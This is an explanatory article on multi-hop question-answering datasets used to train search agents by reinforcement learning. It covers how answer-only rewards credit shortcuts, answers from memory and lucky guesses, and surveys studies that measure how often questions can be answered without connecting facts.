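# Correct answers from faulty searches in multi-hop question-answering training

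## What is a multi-hop question, and when is a search for its answer faulty?

A search agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and then answers. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Many of the training questions are multi-hop, which means they are meant to require connecting two or more facts, usually from different documents. Answering them should therefore give the model practice in searching step by step.

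The score usually depends only on the final answer, but a model can often reach the right answer without doing the search that the question's writer intended. The model then gets the same reward as if it had done that search, and training reinforces whatever it did instead.

### Hops and bridges

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) takes its opening example from HotpotQA, a widely used dataset of multi-hop questions. The example is a question about the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

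The intended route has two steps. Wikipedia's page on the reserve identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the page on the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. Each step is a hop, meaning that it finds a fact that a later step or the final answer depends on. The bonobo is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that the first hop must identify before the agent can look up the next fact. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). In that paper's example, a question about the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

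A comparison question usually has no bridge. To find out whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, one must look up both birth dates, in either order. With a small change of wording, one page can be enough. Min and colleagues point out that one can answer "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" from Roth's page alone, since the answer is Roth if the page describes an Englishman and Childers if it doesn't.

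Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hop. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the term ambiguous and propose a general definition in which a question is multi-hop if at least two pieces of text together establish the answer, and each step along the chain of those pieces is a hop. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts the distinct documents from which a model draws evidence. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, draw the steps as a graph, with an arrow wherever one step relies on the result of another. The bonobo question has two hops under all of these definitions. For judging a search, though, the dependencies between steps matter more than the number of documents, because an agent can open two documents without using the first to find or interpret the second.

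Five datasets come up again and again in research on search agents:

- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, which crowd workers wrote after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated them from templates, using Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. Just over half involve a comparison.
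- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which Trivedi and colleagues made by chaining existing single-hop questions together.
- Bamboogle is a hand-made set of 125 two-hop questions, all of them beyond a popular internet search engine according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*.
- BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes them. *DeepStress* (2026), which uses a derivative called BrowseComp-Plus, adds that the questions start from a target entity and work backwards to a list of constraints.

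### Reading and searching are different tasks

In the reading setting, one of HotpotQA's two forms, the model receives ten paragraphs along with the question. Two are gold documents, which the annotators marked as containing a fact needed for the answer, and eight are distractors that resemble the question in wording. For the bonobo question, the distractors describe reserves, parks, islands and a French commune. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can copy the former name from it without learning what lives in the Lomako reserve. Min and colleagues conclude that a question with two parts does not always require multi-hop reasoning, because the need for it depends on the supplied evidence as well as the question.

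In the open setting, where search agents work, the model has to find its own paragraphs. When Chen and colleagues tested their agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, they discarded the paragraphs that came with the questions and kept only the questions and answers.

The open setting seems at first to fix the problem, because the second hop appears to need the first. Wikipedia covers many animals, so "take the only animal" no longer works. Min and colleagues also tried a word-matching search with the question as the query, and it failed to return the bonobo page because the question never mentions bonobos.

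But some questions have only one real hop in any setting. One HotpotQA question asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds two descriptions of the founder that aren't needed to answer it. Models have also changed since 2019. The reading model that Min and colleagues built could only copy words from a paragraph it was given, or reply yes or no. A current language model also has parametric memory, meaning facts stored in its weights that it can state without retrieving anything. *DeepStress* notes that HotpotQA answers often involve general knowledge of this sort, and that models have probably seen the underlying Wikipedia text in training.

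### The loop and the reward

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe a search agent as a loop. The model reasons about what it still needs, writes a query, and receives the results. It repeats these steps, using the results so far, until it judges that it has enough information to answer.

In Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, whenever the model writes a query between two markers, a program pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts the top three passages and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its action limit. The full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer, is called a trajectory, or rollout.

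The Search-R1 prompt lets the model search when it finds that it lacks some knowledge and answer directly when it finds that it doesn't, but never requires a search. The team deliberately kept the prompt loose so they could observe what the model learned without steering it towards particular habits.

Search-R1 then applies an outcome reward, a training reward computed from the final answer alone. Its measure is exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference after normalisation (typically lower case, without punctuation or articles) and 0 otherwise. ReSearch, the training method of Chen and colleagues, uses F1, which measures the overlap of words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

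F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An answer with no overlap at all still earns 0.1 in ReSearch, provided that the trajectory follows the required format.

Under these measures, an agent that searches properly can score less than one that guesses well. The reference answer to the bonobo question is "pygmy chimpanzee". The reply "chimpanzee" has P = 1 and R = 1/2, so it scores 0.67 under F1 and 0 under EM. "Dwarf chimpanzee", a less common old name that appears on the bonobo page itself, scores 0.5 under F1 and 0 under EM. "Bonobo" scores 0 under EM and 0.1 in ReSearch, even if the agent found both pages and merely gave the current name instead of the old one.

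ReSearch samples a group of trajectories for each question, scores them all, and pushes the model towards those that score above the group's average. Search-R1 can run the same way, though its default algorithm compares each reward with a learned estimate. In both systems, the score does not depend on the content of the queries or the retrieved passages. ReSearch's format check tests only whether the markers are in the right places.

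This recipe is still in wide use. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) call Search-R1 the most widely adopted baseline among outcome-reward methods. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) follows Search-R1 by training on a mixture of 169,615 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

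### Four routes to "pygmy chimpanzee"

Suppose an agent in training attempts the bonobo question four times, as follows. The details are made up, except for the contents of the Wikipedia pages.

A complete search begins with the query "Lomako Yokokala reserve protected animal". The results include the page on the Lomako Forest Reserve, which mentions bonobos. The agent then searches for "bonobo former name". This returns the bonobo page, which gives the old name in its first sentence. The agent answers "pygmy chimpanzee".

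In a single-hop shortcut, the agent searches for "endangered animal formerly called" and finds the bonobo page among the results. No other result gives an animal's former name, so the agent stops searching and answers "pygmy chimpanzee". It has not looked up the reserve, and nothing it has retrieved connects the reserve with bonobos.

An agent that answers from memory might first paste in the whole question as a query. The search engine matches the words "réserve naturelle" and returns pages about Saint Barthélemy and Guadeloupe. Several of HotpotQA's distractors for this question are these pages. The agent ignores them and writes that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos, once known as pygmy chimpanzees. Both statements are true, but neither comes from the retrieved text. The agent then answers "pygmy chimpanzee".

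An agent can also guess after the same query returns the same useless pages. It has no stored fact about the reserve, so it reasons that the name sounds Central African, that a reserve there might well protect apes, and that one ape has a familiar older name. It then answers "pygmy chimpanzee".

All four trajectories score 1 under EM and 1 under F1. The final-answer score cannot tell them apart.

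Only the complete search ends in a grounded answer, one that the text retrieved in the same trajectory establishes. A faulty search is a trajectory that skips a needed hop or whose retrieved text does not establish the answer given. The shortcut, the answer from memory and the guess are all faulty searches.

"Faulty" describes the search, not the answer. An answer from memory is good enough for someone who only wants to know about bonobos, and the Search-R1 prompt permits it. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists answering from internal knowledge without searching among the deficient behaviours of trained agents, particularly on questions that require outside or up-to-date information. The objection is that a model that gets full reward while ignoring its search results doesn't practise using them, and it will need that practice for questions whose answers it doesn't know.

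A shortcut is not always a faulty search. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips a hop the question's writer meant to require, and sometimes that hop is unnecessary. Mavi and colleagues give the example of a question about who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. The writer intends one lookup for the year and another for the president. If another page names Franklin D. Roosevelt as president at the outbreak of the war, an agent that finds it has a grounded answer after one hop and should not be marked down for skipping the other.

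### How much luck does a guess need?

The bonobo guess is unlikely to be right, but guesses at comparison questions often have better odds. Yang and colleagues added yes/no questions to HotpotQA so that readers would need both pages. One page is enough to work out whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but a reader needs two to work out whether the bands come from the same country. However, a yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a coin toss gets full reward half the time. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) uses the same 50% chance rate for yes/no questions and for questions that offer two options. The six frontier models it tested did better than chance on such questions without seeing any documents, which suggests that memory improved their guesses.

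*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) separates luck from knowledge by leaving a value out of each prompt. Two hidden versions of the world fit everything the model can see, and the same answer is right in one version and wrong in the other. In 64 cases the model needed to fetch evidence before answering, and in 21 of them it gave an unsupported answer. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by luck, but a plain count of correct answers would have credited all eleven. A near-even split is expected from this design, so it doesn't show how often models get lucky in ordinary use.

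### What the rest of the record adds

The answer alone is not enough to tell the four bonobo trajectories apart. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) checks whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search properly uses the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. The trajectory that answered from memory would pass the last check, since the model had just written out both facts, but it would fail the second because the model ignored the search results.

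In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn each of 1,350 trajectories from five agents into a graph that connects the parts of the final answer to the queries whose results support them. A part with no such support gets an arrow from a node labelled prior knowledge. They then scored how well each answer was supported. The scores separated correct from incorrect trajectories fairly well, so a right answer is some evidence of a sound search, but it is far from conclusive. Among 100 trajectories they chose because the support score and the correctness disagreed, 32 had the right answer and poor support. Some of these agents had searched too much and too diffusely, while a smaller group had relied on prior knowledge that happened to be correct.

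Those were finished agents, many of them working on questions chosen for difficulty. Training sets are easier, and on them Zhao and colleagues found that models answered some questions correctly even when the gold documents were missing from the searchable corpus. It is harder to tell whether such an answer came from memory or from a guess. If the model in the bonobo example had phrased its guess more confidently, the log would have looked just like the log of an answer from memory. Only further questioning of the model, with the search engine switched off, could have shown the difference.

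## How many multi-hop questions can be answered without connecting the facts?

In 2019, three research teams audited HotpotQA, and all found that many of its questions, as presented to models, did not need two hops. The reading models of that time are obsolete, but developers still train search agents on the same questions, so the audits' findings about the questions remain useful.

### The audits of 2019

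Min and colleagues built a model that could not connect two paragraphs because it processed the question with only one paragraph at a time. The model, a version of the early language model BERT, produced an answer for each paragraph and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. A program then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. In HotpotQA's reading setting, which supplies ten paragraphs per question, the model reached 67.08 F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 69.76 for the best system in the team's comparison.

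The model didn't need much of the question either. Its F1 fell only to 52.13 when the team cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name", which doesn't mention a reserve or an animal.

People can often answer multi-hop questions with one hop missing. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions, in which one page leads to an entity and a second page gives the answer. Those who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1, while those who saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the bridge entity, still scored 82.06.

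The team then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out what made this possible:

- 27 were multi-hop. One asks for the city of the university where the psychologist Ralph Hefferline taught. The ten paragraphs describe several universities, so a reader has to find out which one was his.
- 35 had weak distractors. One asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held. Only one paragraph describes an actress with a government position, so the film doesn't matter. The bonobo question has the same weakness.
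- 26 had redundant evidence. As with the founder of Kaiser Ventures, part of the question is enough to find the answer.
- 8 had only one hop to begin with. One asks for the release date of an album by the band Poison, and a single sentence gives it.

The other four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Comparison questions were a better test of connecting facts. By the team's rules, 45% needed both pages and another 36% might need them, depending on the context. The single-paragraph model scored about 54 and 56 F1 on these two groups, which is close to chance for questions that mostly have two possible answers. It scored 70.54 F1 on the 17% that need only one page.

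In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) had a model pick the sentence containing the answer, scoring each sentence without seeing the others. It picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended solution links the family to the Oberoi Group, and the group to Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Finding the right sentence is easier than answering the question, and Chen and Durrett warn that some sentences contain several plausible answers, so 57.2% may overestimate the share of questions that can be answered without connecting the facts.

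Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the documents to each correct answer. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, while two models that could read the documents scored 68.75% and 70.01%. The model without documents had presumably learned from its training data what type of answer goes with what type of question. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that random wrong options make this easy, and search agents don't usually get a list of options. The result therefore applies more to questions that offer a choice in their wording than to HotpotQA as a whole.

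*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) found word-matching shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A reader is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, first, but can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", just by searching the ten paragraphs provided for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992".

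To see whether models relied on such matches, Jiang and Bansal added misleading paragraphs. They copied the paragraph with the answer, changed the answer ("Goalkeeper" became "Defender") and replaced the names that linked the paragraph to the rest of the chain. The copy still matched the words of the question but was about somebody else, so the original answer remained the only correct one. A standard reading model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67. Adding paragraphs could not make some questions require a second hop, because a single paragraph was enough to answer them. For "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?", one paragraph both calls the film her debut and names its producers.

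The hand counts come from small samples. Allowing for chance, Jiang and Bansal's 26 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 38% to 66%, and Min and colleagues' 69 out of 100 with about 60% to 78%. The two counts also use different definitions, since Jiang and Bansal counted only word-matching. It is still fair to conclude that half or more of HotpotQA's bridge questions could be answered in one hop when they came with their original ten paragraphs.

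Better distractors remove only some of these shortcuts. When Min and colleagues used their single-paragraph model to select the eight most convincing distractors, its score dropped from 67.08 to 46.84 F1. After training on examples with distractors of this kind, it recovered to 60.10. This model reads one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to connect paragraphs and must have used other cues within them. Jiang and Bansal's model also recovered with training, from 26.67 to 37.65, but it had access to all the paragraphs at once, so some of its gain may have come from better reasoning.

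### Did the models take the shortcuts?

A restricted model's success shows that shortcuts exist, but a more capable model might not use them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test that can be applied to any model to detect disconnected reasoning, which means reaching the answer by handling the supporting facts separately, without using one to find or interpret another.

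In their example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to 1947. A connected reader uses the year from the first fact to identify India. A disconnected reader notices that only one fact in the context mentions a country becoming independent, and answers "India" without checking the year.

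The test runs as follows, with made-up confidence figures:

1. Remove the Cold War fact and ask the question. The model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.9.
2. Put the Cold War fact back, remove the India fact and ask again. The model answers "Germany" with a confidence of 0.2.
3. Keep the more confident answer, "India".
4. Compare it with the reference answer. They match, so the model can get this question right without ever having both facts in front of it.

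For each question, the credit for disconnected reasoning is

min(score with all the facts, score on the test).

Taking the minimum prevents a lucky answer on the test from counting when the model got the original question wrong. The rest of the ordinary score is the credit for connected reasoning. With more than two supporting facts, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups, which gives 2^(n−1) − 1 divisions for n facts. An answer counts as disconnected if the model succeeds on any one of these divisions.

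XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but by this measure only 17.5 of those points came from connected reasoning. A much simpler and older type of network scored 60.2, with about the same number of points from connected reasoning. Almost all of the apparent progress between the two models therefore came from disconnected reasoning.

As a check, the team ran the test on a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. Its test score was nearly identical to its ordinary score, as expected for a model that cannot connect facts across paragraphs. The team also considered whether contexts with a missing fact might confuse a model that had never seen one, but training the models on 1% or 5% of the test data barely changed the estimates.

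The 17.5 points still don't directly measure how XLNet reached its answers, because a model that can answer without the Cold War fact might use that fact properly when it is there. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that a model may already have learned the missing fact in training. If it has learned that the Cold War began in 1947, it can connect that year with India's independence, and the test will wrongly count the answer as disconnected. This problem mattered less for the models of 2020 than for current ones, which have learned far more facts.

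The same team proposed a way to make shortcuts less effective. The model must answer the question and also judge whether it has enough information to do so. Each question comes in three versions. One lacks the Cold War fact, one lacks the India fact, and one has both but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so that all three have the same number of paragraphs. If the model misjudges whether any version has enough information, it gets no credit for the question. Otherwise, it gets the usual score for its answer to the complete version.

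A disconnected reader has trouble recognizing insufficient evidence. When the fact about the Cold War is removed, it still finds India, and it can find another fact about the start of a war, this one in 1950. It then has one fact of each required type, so it classifies the evidence as sufficient, although the years don't match.

To measure the effect, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to score as high as it could by disconnected reasoning. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 under the new rules. The drop is large, but 40.7 is still a high score to reach without connecting the facts. A check of 115 questions found only two in which another paragraph could replace the missing one, so mislabelled examples are unlikely to explain much of the result. MuSiQue, a later dataset from a team that included the same researchers, was built with a filter against disconnected reasoning.

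### Does open search remove the problem?

All of this concerns the reading setting, and shortcuts appear to work less well in open search. When Min and colleagues gave their single-paragraph model ten paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia, its F1 score fell from 67.08 to 38.40.

But other models' scores fell just as far. DecompRC, a system that breaks a question into simpler ones, dropped from 69.63 to 40.65. If open search had lowered scores mainly because models skipped hops, DecompRC should have dropped less, since it is designed to take the hops one by one.

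Much of the drop in score came from the word-matching search engine, which tended to miss pages like the one on bonobos. Giving the model 500 retrieved paragraphs instead of ten raised its score only to 39.12, still 28 points below the original. Adding the two gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.12, closing half of that gap even though the model still couldn't connect the two.

Retrieval has improved since then but still fails often. *DetouR* (2026) examined the gold pages that four search agents never found. On HotpotQA, 53% to 73% of these pages, depending on the agent, were one link away from a top-three result from an earlier search. An agent with a low score in open search may therefore have understood the question and planned both hops but failed to retrieve the second page, so we can't infer from the score how many of the questions needed two hops.

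Min and colleagues' categories are more helpful for that. Weak distractors affected 35 of their 100 bridge questions, and many of those probably do become multi-hop in open search, since Wikipedia covers many actresses who held government positions, for example. The 26 questions with redundant evidence and the 8 with only one hop stay single-hop in any corpus. Kaiser Ventures, for instance, has one founder no matter how many pages are searched. These two groups make up 34% of the bridge sample, give or take nine points. Comparison questions are 21% of HotpotQA's validation set, and 17% of those need only one page, so the estimate for the whole set is about 30%.

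The true share for a search agent is probably somewhat higher. An agent such as Search-R1 sees three passages per query, not all of Wikipedia. If only one of them contains an answer of the right type, the agent is in the same position as a reader with weak distractors. How often this happens depends on the search engine and the query, and the 2019 audits didn't measure it.

Later datasets for training search agents use much longer chains of clues, but length alone does not prevent shortcuts. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, give a formal reason. They treat a question as a set of clues and call a subset of the clues identifying if only one candidate satisfies all of them. For an agent that answers from retrieved evidence alone, the number of searches is at least

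Q* = min Q(P), taken over all identifying subsets P,

where Q(P) is the smallest number of searches that can verify the clues in P. For the Kaiser Ventures question, "founded Kaiser Ventures" is an identifying subset by itself. If one search confirms it, Q* is 1, however many other clues the question contains.

Deng and colleagues list four ways an agent can answer a long question in fewer steps than it seems to require. One search result may cover several clues, or one clue may be enough to identify the answer. A name or number in the question may let the agent search directly for a later step. The model may also have learned the answer in training.

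They then ran the same agent on several public datasets. On OpenSeeker, a set of synthetic search questions, successful attempts used an average of 50.2 searches. Yet the correct answer first appeared, in the search results or in the model's own text, after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of successful attempts, the model wrote the answer before any search result contained it. The two averages aren't directly comparable because a round can include several searches, and the agent may have used many of its later searches to check the answer. Still, a high search count clearly doesn't prove that the agent needed that many searches to find the answer.

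### Current models on the old questions

The models of 2019 trained on thousands of HotpotQA examples and could pick up the dataset's quirks. General-purpose large language models can answer the same questions with a few examples or none, which might have solved the problem.

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) reports that misleading word matches no longer did much harm to models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, but complete false chains of reasoning cut F1 by up to 45% in relative terms. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The correct answer is Adam Dawes, who remade *Spy Hunter*. The researchers added a paragraph describing *Road Blaster* as a 1983 combat game by Atari and another saying that Jonathan Fields had remade it in 2003. GPT-4 switched its answer to Jonathan Fields.

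GPT-4 may not have skipped a hop here. It could have reached the same wrong answer by following both steps of the false chain and overlooking the developer's name, or by looking only for a 2003 remake, which would be the old shortcut.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives a clearer example of a skipped hop. A model had to name the county that contains Mark Dismore's birthplace. One paragraph described Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and the model correctly answered "Hancock County". But when the researchers asked it where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

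Their experiments changed MuSiQue questions in two stages. The first stage rewrote the gold paragraphs around invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the second added false chains that branched off at different hops. The exact-match score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell from 59.08 to 50.86 with the invented facts and to 47.74 when the false chains were added. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 34.96 to 24.77 and then to 19.30. Both models lost more in the first stage, which suggests that they had been relying partly on memory even though they were instructed to use only the supplied text. But a language model did the rewriting, and some of the loss may come from paragraphs that were harder to follow.

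Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, point out a general weakness of such experiments. Making a question harder lowers the score, but the lower score doesn't show that a model had been skipping hops before. They went back to the approach of removing evidence. They took questions that a model answered correctly with all the evidence present, removed the supporting evidence for one hop at a time, and counted how often the model then failed. They call the result the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR):

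BNR = average over correctly answered questions of (removals that cause a wrong answer ÷ removals tried).

Suppose a model answers the bonobo question correctly, still answers correctly without the text on the reserve, and fails without the text on bonobos. The question then contributes 1/2. If a model needs every hop of every question, BNR is 100%.

The team tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and on 300 from each of the other datasets. As a control, they removed a similar amount of unrelated text. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

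| Questions | BNR | Correct with all evidence | Correct with unrelated text removed | Correct with one support removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA with the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On HotpotQA, current models that can answer a question stop answering it correctly after only about one removal in six. MuSiQue was designed to make every hop necessary, but its figure is still only about one in four. The three models differ little, with BNRs between 15.6% and 17.2% on HotpotQA and between 25.2% and 28.9% on MuSiQue. BNRs were lowest, between 6.6% and 8.1%, on FRAMES, a set of questions with links to the Wikipedia articles they draw on. The models answered about 98% of the FRAMES questions correctly, but that test covered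 only 81 selected questions, and a language model had to infer the hops because FRAMES doesn't mark them.

The last row of the table shows how much models have improved since 2024. With false chains in the context, the three models answered 87.8% of the questions correctly when they had all the evidence. When a support was missing, the false chains lowered accuracy to 44.8%, presumably because a model that had to guess had a tempting wrong answer to choose.

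BNR shares a limitation with the 2020 test. As Tao and colleagues say, it measures whether the model still answers correctly after evidence is removed, not whether the model used that evidence when it had it. A sensible reader who knows that a page is missing will make their best guess, which is often right. A low BNR does establish that the model had another way to answer the question.

### Memory or weak distractors?

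Weak distractors alone cannot explain the low HotpotQA figure. Each question has two supports, and one of them usually contains the answer. If every failure came from removing that support, a BNR of 16.6% would mean that models failed in 33.2% of those cases and still answered correctly in the other two-thirds. In some of these successes, the answer may still have been available, because the wording of a comparison question often includes it, and because the team removed only the supporting sentences and may have left it elsewhere in the text. Memory is the obvious explanation for many of the rest.

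*GRASP* (2026) also reports that a Gemini model did surprisingly well on HotpotQA with no documents at all, and much worse on MuSiQue. A model can also memorize a direct association between the first and last entities in a chain, which lets it skip the facts in between. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes one line of research in which removing such associations cut performance on multi-step questions by nearly a factor of three.

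Tao and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of memory from that of weak distractors. They took 73 MuSiQue questions on which the three current models had an average BNR of 23.3%. They replaced the people, places and things in each chain with invented ones and inserted the new facts into the original passages. After this change, which should have made memory useless, the BNR rose to 57.9%.

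Even that figure leaves a lot of room for shortcuts. The sample has 39 two-hop, 23 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, so removing the final hop, which gives the answer, accounts for about 41% of the measure. Because the answers were invented, a model without that passage should nearly always fail. If it always fails, final hops contribute 41 of the 57.9 points and earlier hops contribute only 17 of a possible 59, so models recovered from losing an earlier hop about 70% of the time. The true rate is lower if models sometimes guessed the invented answers, and the inserted facts may have been unusually easy to spot among passages about real people and places. But answering without an earlier hop is the shortcut that the 2019 audits described, in which a model finds the one statement that fits the end of the question and never does the first hop.

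The team then added two types of competing chain that led to different answers. Either type alone raised the BNR to between 85% and 87%, and both together raised it to 91.3%. With all the evidence, the three current models still answered 82.8% of these questions correctly, while GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 16.4%. Current models can evidently follow a chain of facts when there is no other way to reach the answer, but the original questions seldom required them to.

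## How can one tell whether an agent found its answer or already had it?

If an agent still answers correctly after researchers remove part of the evidence, it must have had another way to reach the answer. In ordinary use, where no evidence is removed, an agent that retrieves relevant pages and answers correctly may have learned the answer from those pages, or it may have had a candidate answer before its first query and searched for pages that supported it.

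### Without the search engine

The simplest test is closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran this test on recent models with four sets of difficult questions. MiniMax M2.5, a model with public weights, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools, although BrowseComp is meant to require long web browsing sessions. Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp. The average over all 24 combinations of model and question set was 38.9%.

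These scores are pass@4, which gives credit for a question if at least one of four attempts is right, so they can overstate accuracy on a single attempt. MiniMax's single-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it answered each credited question correctly only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it answered them correctly every time. The prompt also told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain.

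Four attempts make lucky guesses much more likely. On a yes/no question, the chance that at least one of four coin tosses is right is

1 − (1/2)^4 ≈ 94%.

Pass@4 would be nearly useless for the yes/no questions in HotpotQA because an agent could easily guess the answer in four tries. Lucky guesses are less likely on BrowseComp because it asks for specific names and other short answers. The evidence on whether agents answer from memory is patchier for the older datasets, and the GRASP study's contrast between HotpotQA and MuSiQue suggests that results from one training set may not apply to another.

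Some closed-book success also comes from reasoning rather than recall. One of the four question sets, Humanity's Last Exam, contains expert-level academic questions, and a model can work out some of the answers. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because the team turned off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extended reasoning in the closed-book test but ran Seed 2.0 at high reasoning effort.

The main limitation of the closed-book test is that it measures what a model can do without searching, which may differ from what it does when it searches. A model that could have recalled an answer may still look it up properly, and a model that fails the test may recognize the answer when a search result prompts it. Developers can use closed-book accuracy to identify questions that a model might answer from memory, and some use it to filter training data, but it can't show whether the model found or recalled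 the answer in a particular trajectory.

### Without the evidence

In a second test, *LiveBrowseComp* lets agents search but removes the documents that support the answer. The test uses BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed library of about 100,000 documents and human judgments of which documents help with which question. *LiveBrowseComp* deletes every document marked as evidence or gold from the index, so searches return only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

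If an agent had ignored its search results and answered from memory, it should have scored about as well as it did without a search engine. All six agents scored far worse than that. The table gives their pass@4 scores in percent.

| Model | No search | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
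| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The team argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. In their view, the drop suggests that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when it doesn't confirm them.

The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt included an instruction to guess, while the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both prompts would guess in the closed-book condition and withhold unsupported guesses in the search condition.

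Unhelpful documents alone can also make a model decline to answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this on four other models in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They took BrowseComp-Plus questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again, without search tools. Gemma 4 declined to answer 8.5% of the time with no documents and 57.8% of the time with documents that were on topic but lacked the answer. Qwen3.5's rate rose from 2.0% to 41.8%, while gpt-oss's hardly changed and Nemotron almost always answered. The figures without documents come only from prompts that also suggested an answer, which may have made the models less likely to decline. Even so, unhelpful documents seem to make at least two of the four models less likely to guess.

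To find out how much the wording matters, one could repeat the blocking test with the same instructions in both conditions and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Whatever explains the drop, the models score far lower without the evidence than with it. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran three of the same models on BrowseComp-Plus with the full library. In a single attempt, GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly, Kimi K2.6 69.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 68.6%. With the evidence removed, they answered only 9.4%, 2.3% and 7.0% correctly, even with four attempts. The two studies used different prompts and software, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of over 60 points. When these agents search, they rarely answer correctly unless supporting documents are there to find.

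Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. Agents that retrieved the gold evidence were usually right, while those that missed it almost never were. This is strong evidence against any claim that agents mostly disregard their search results and answer from memory.

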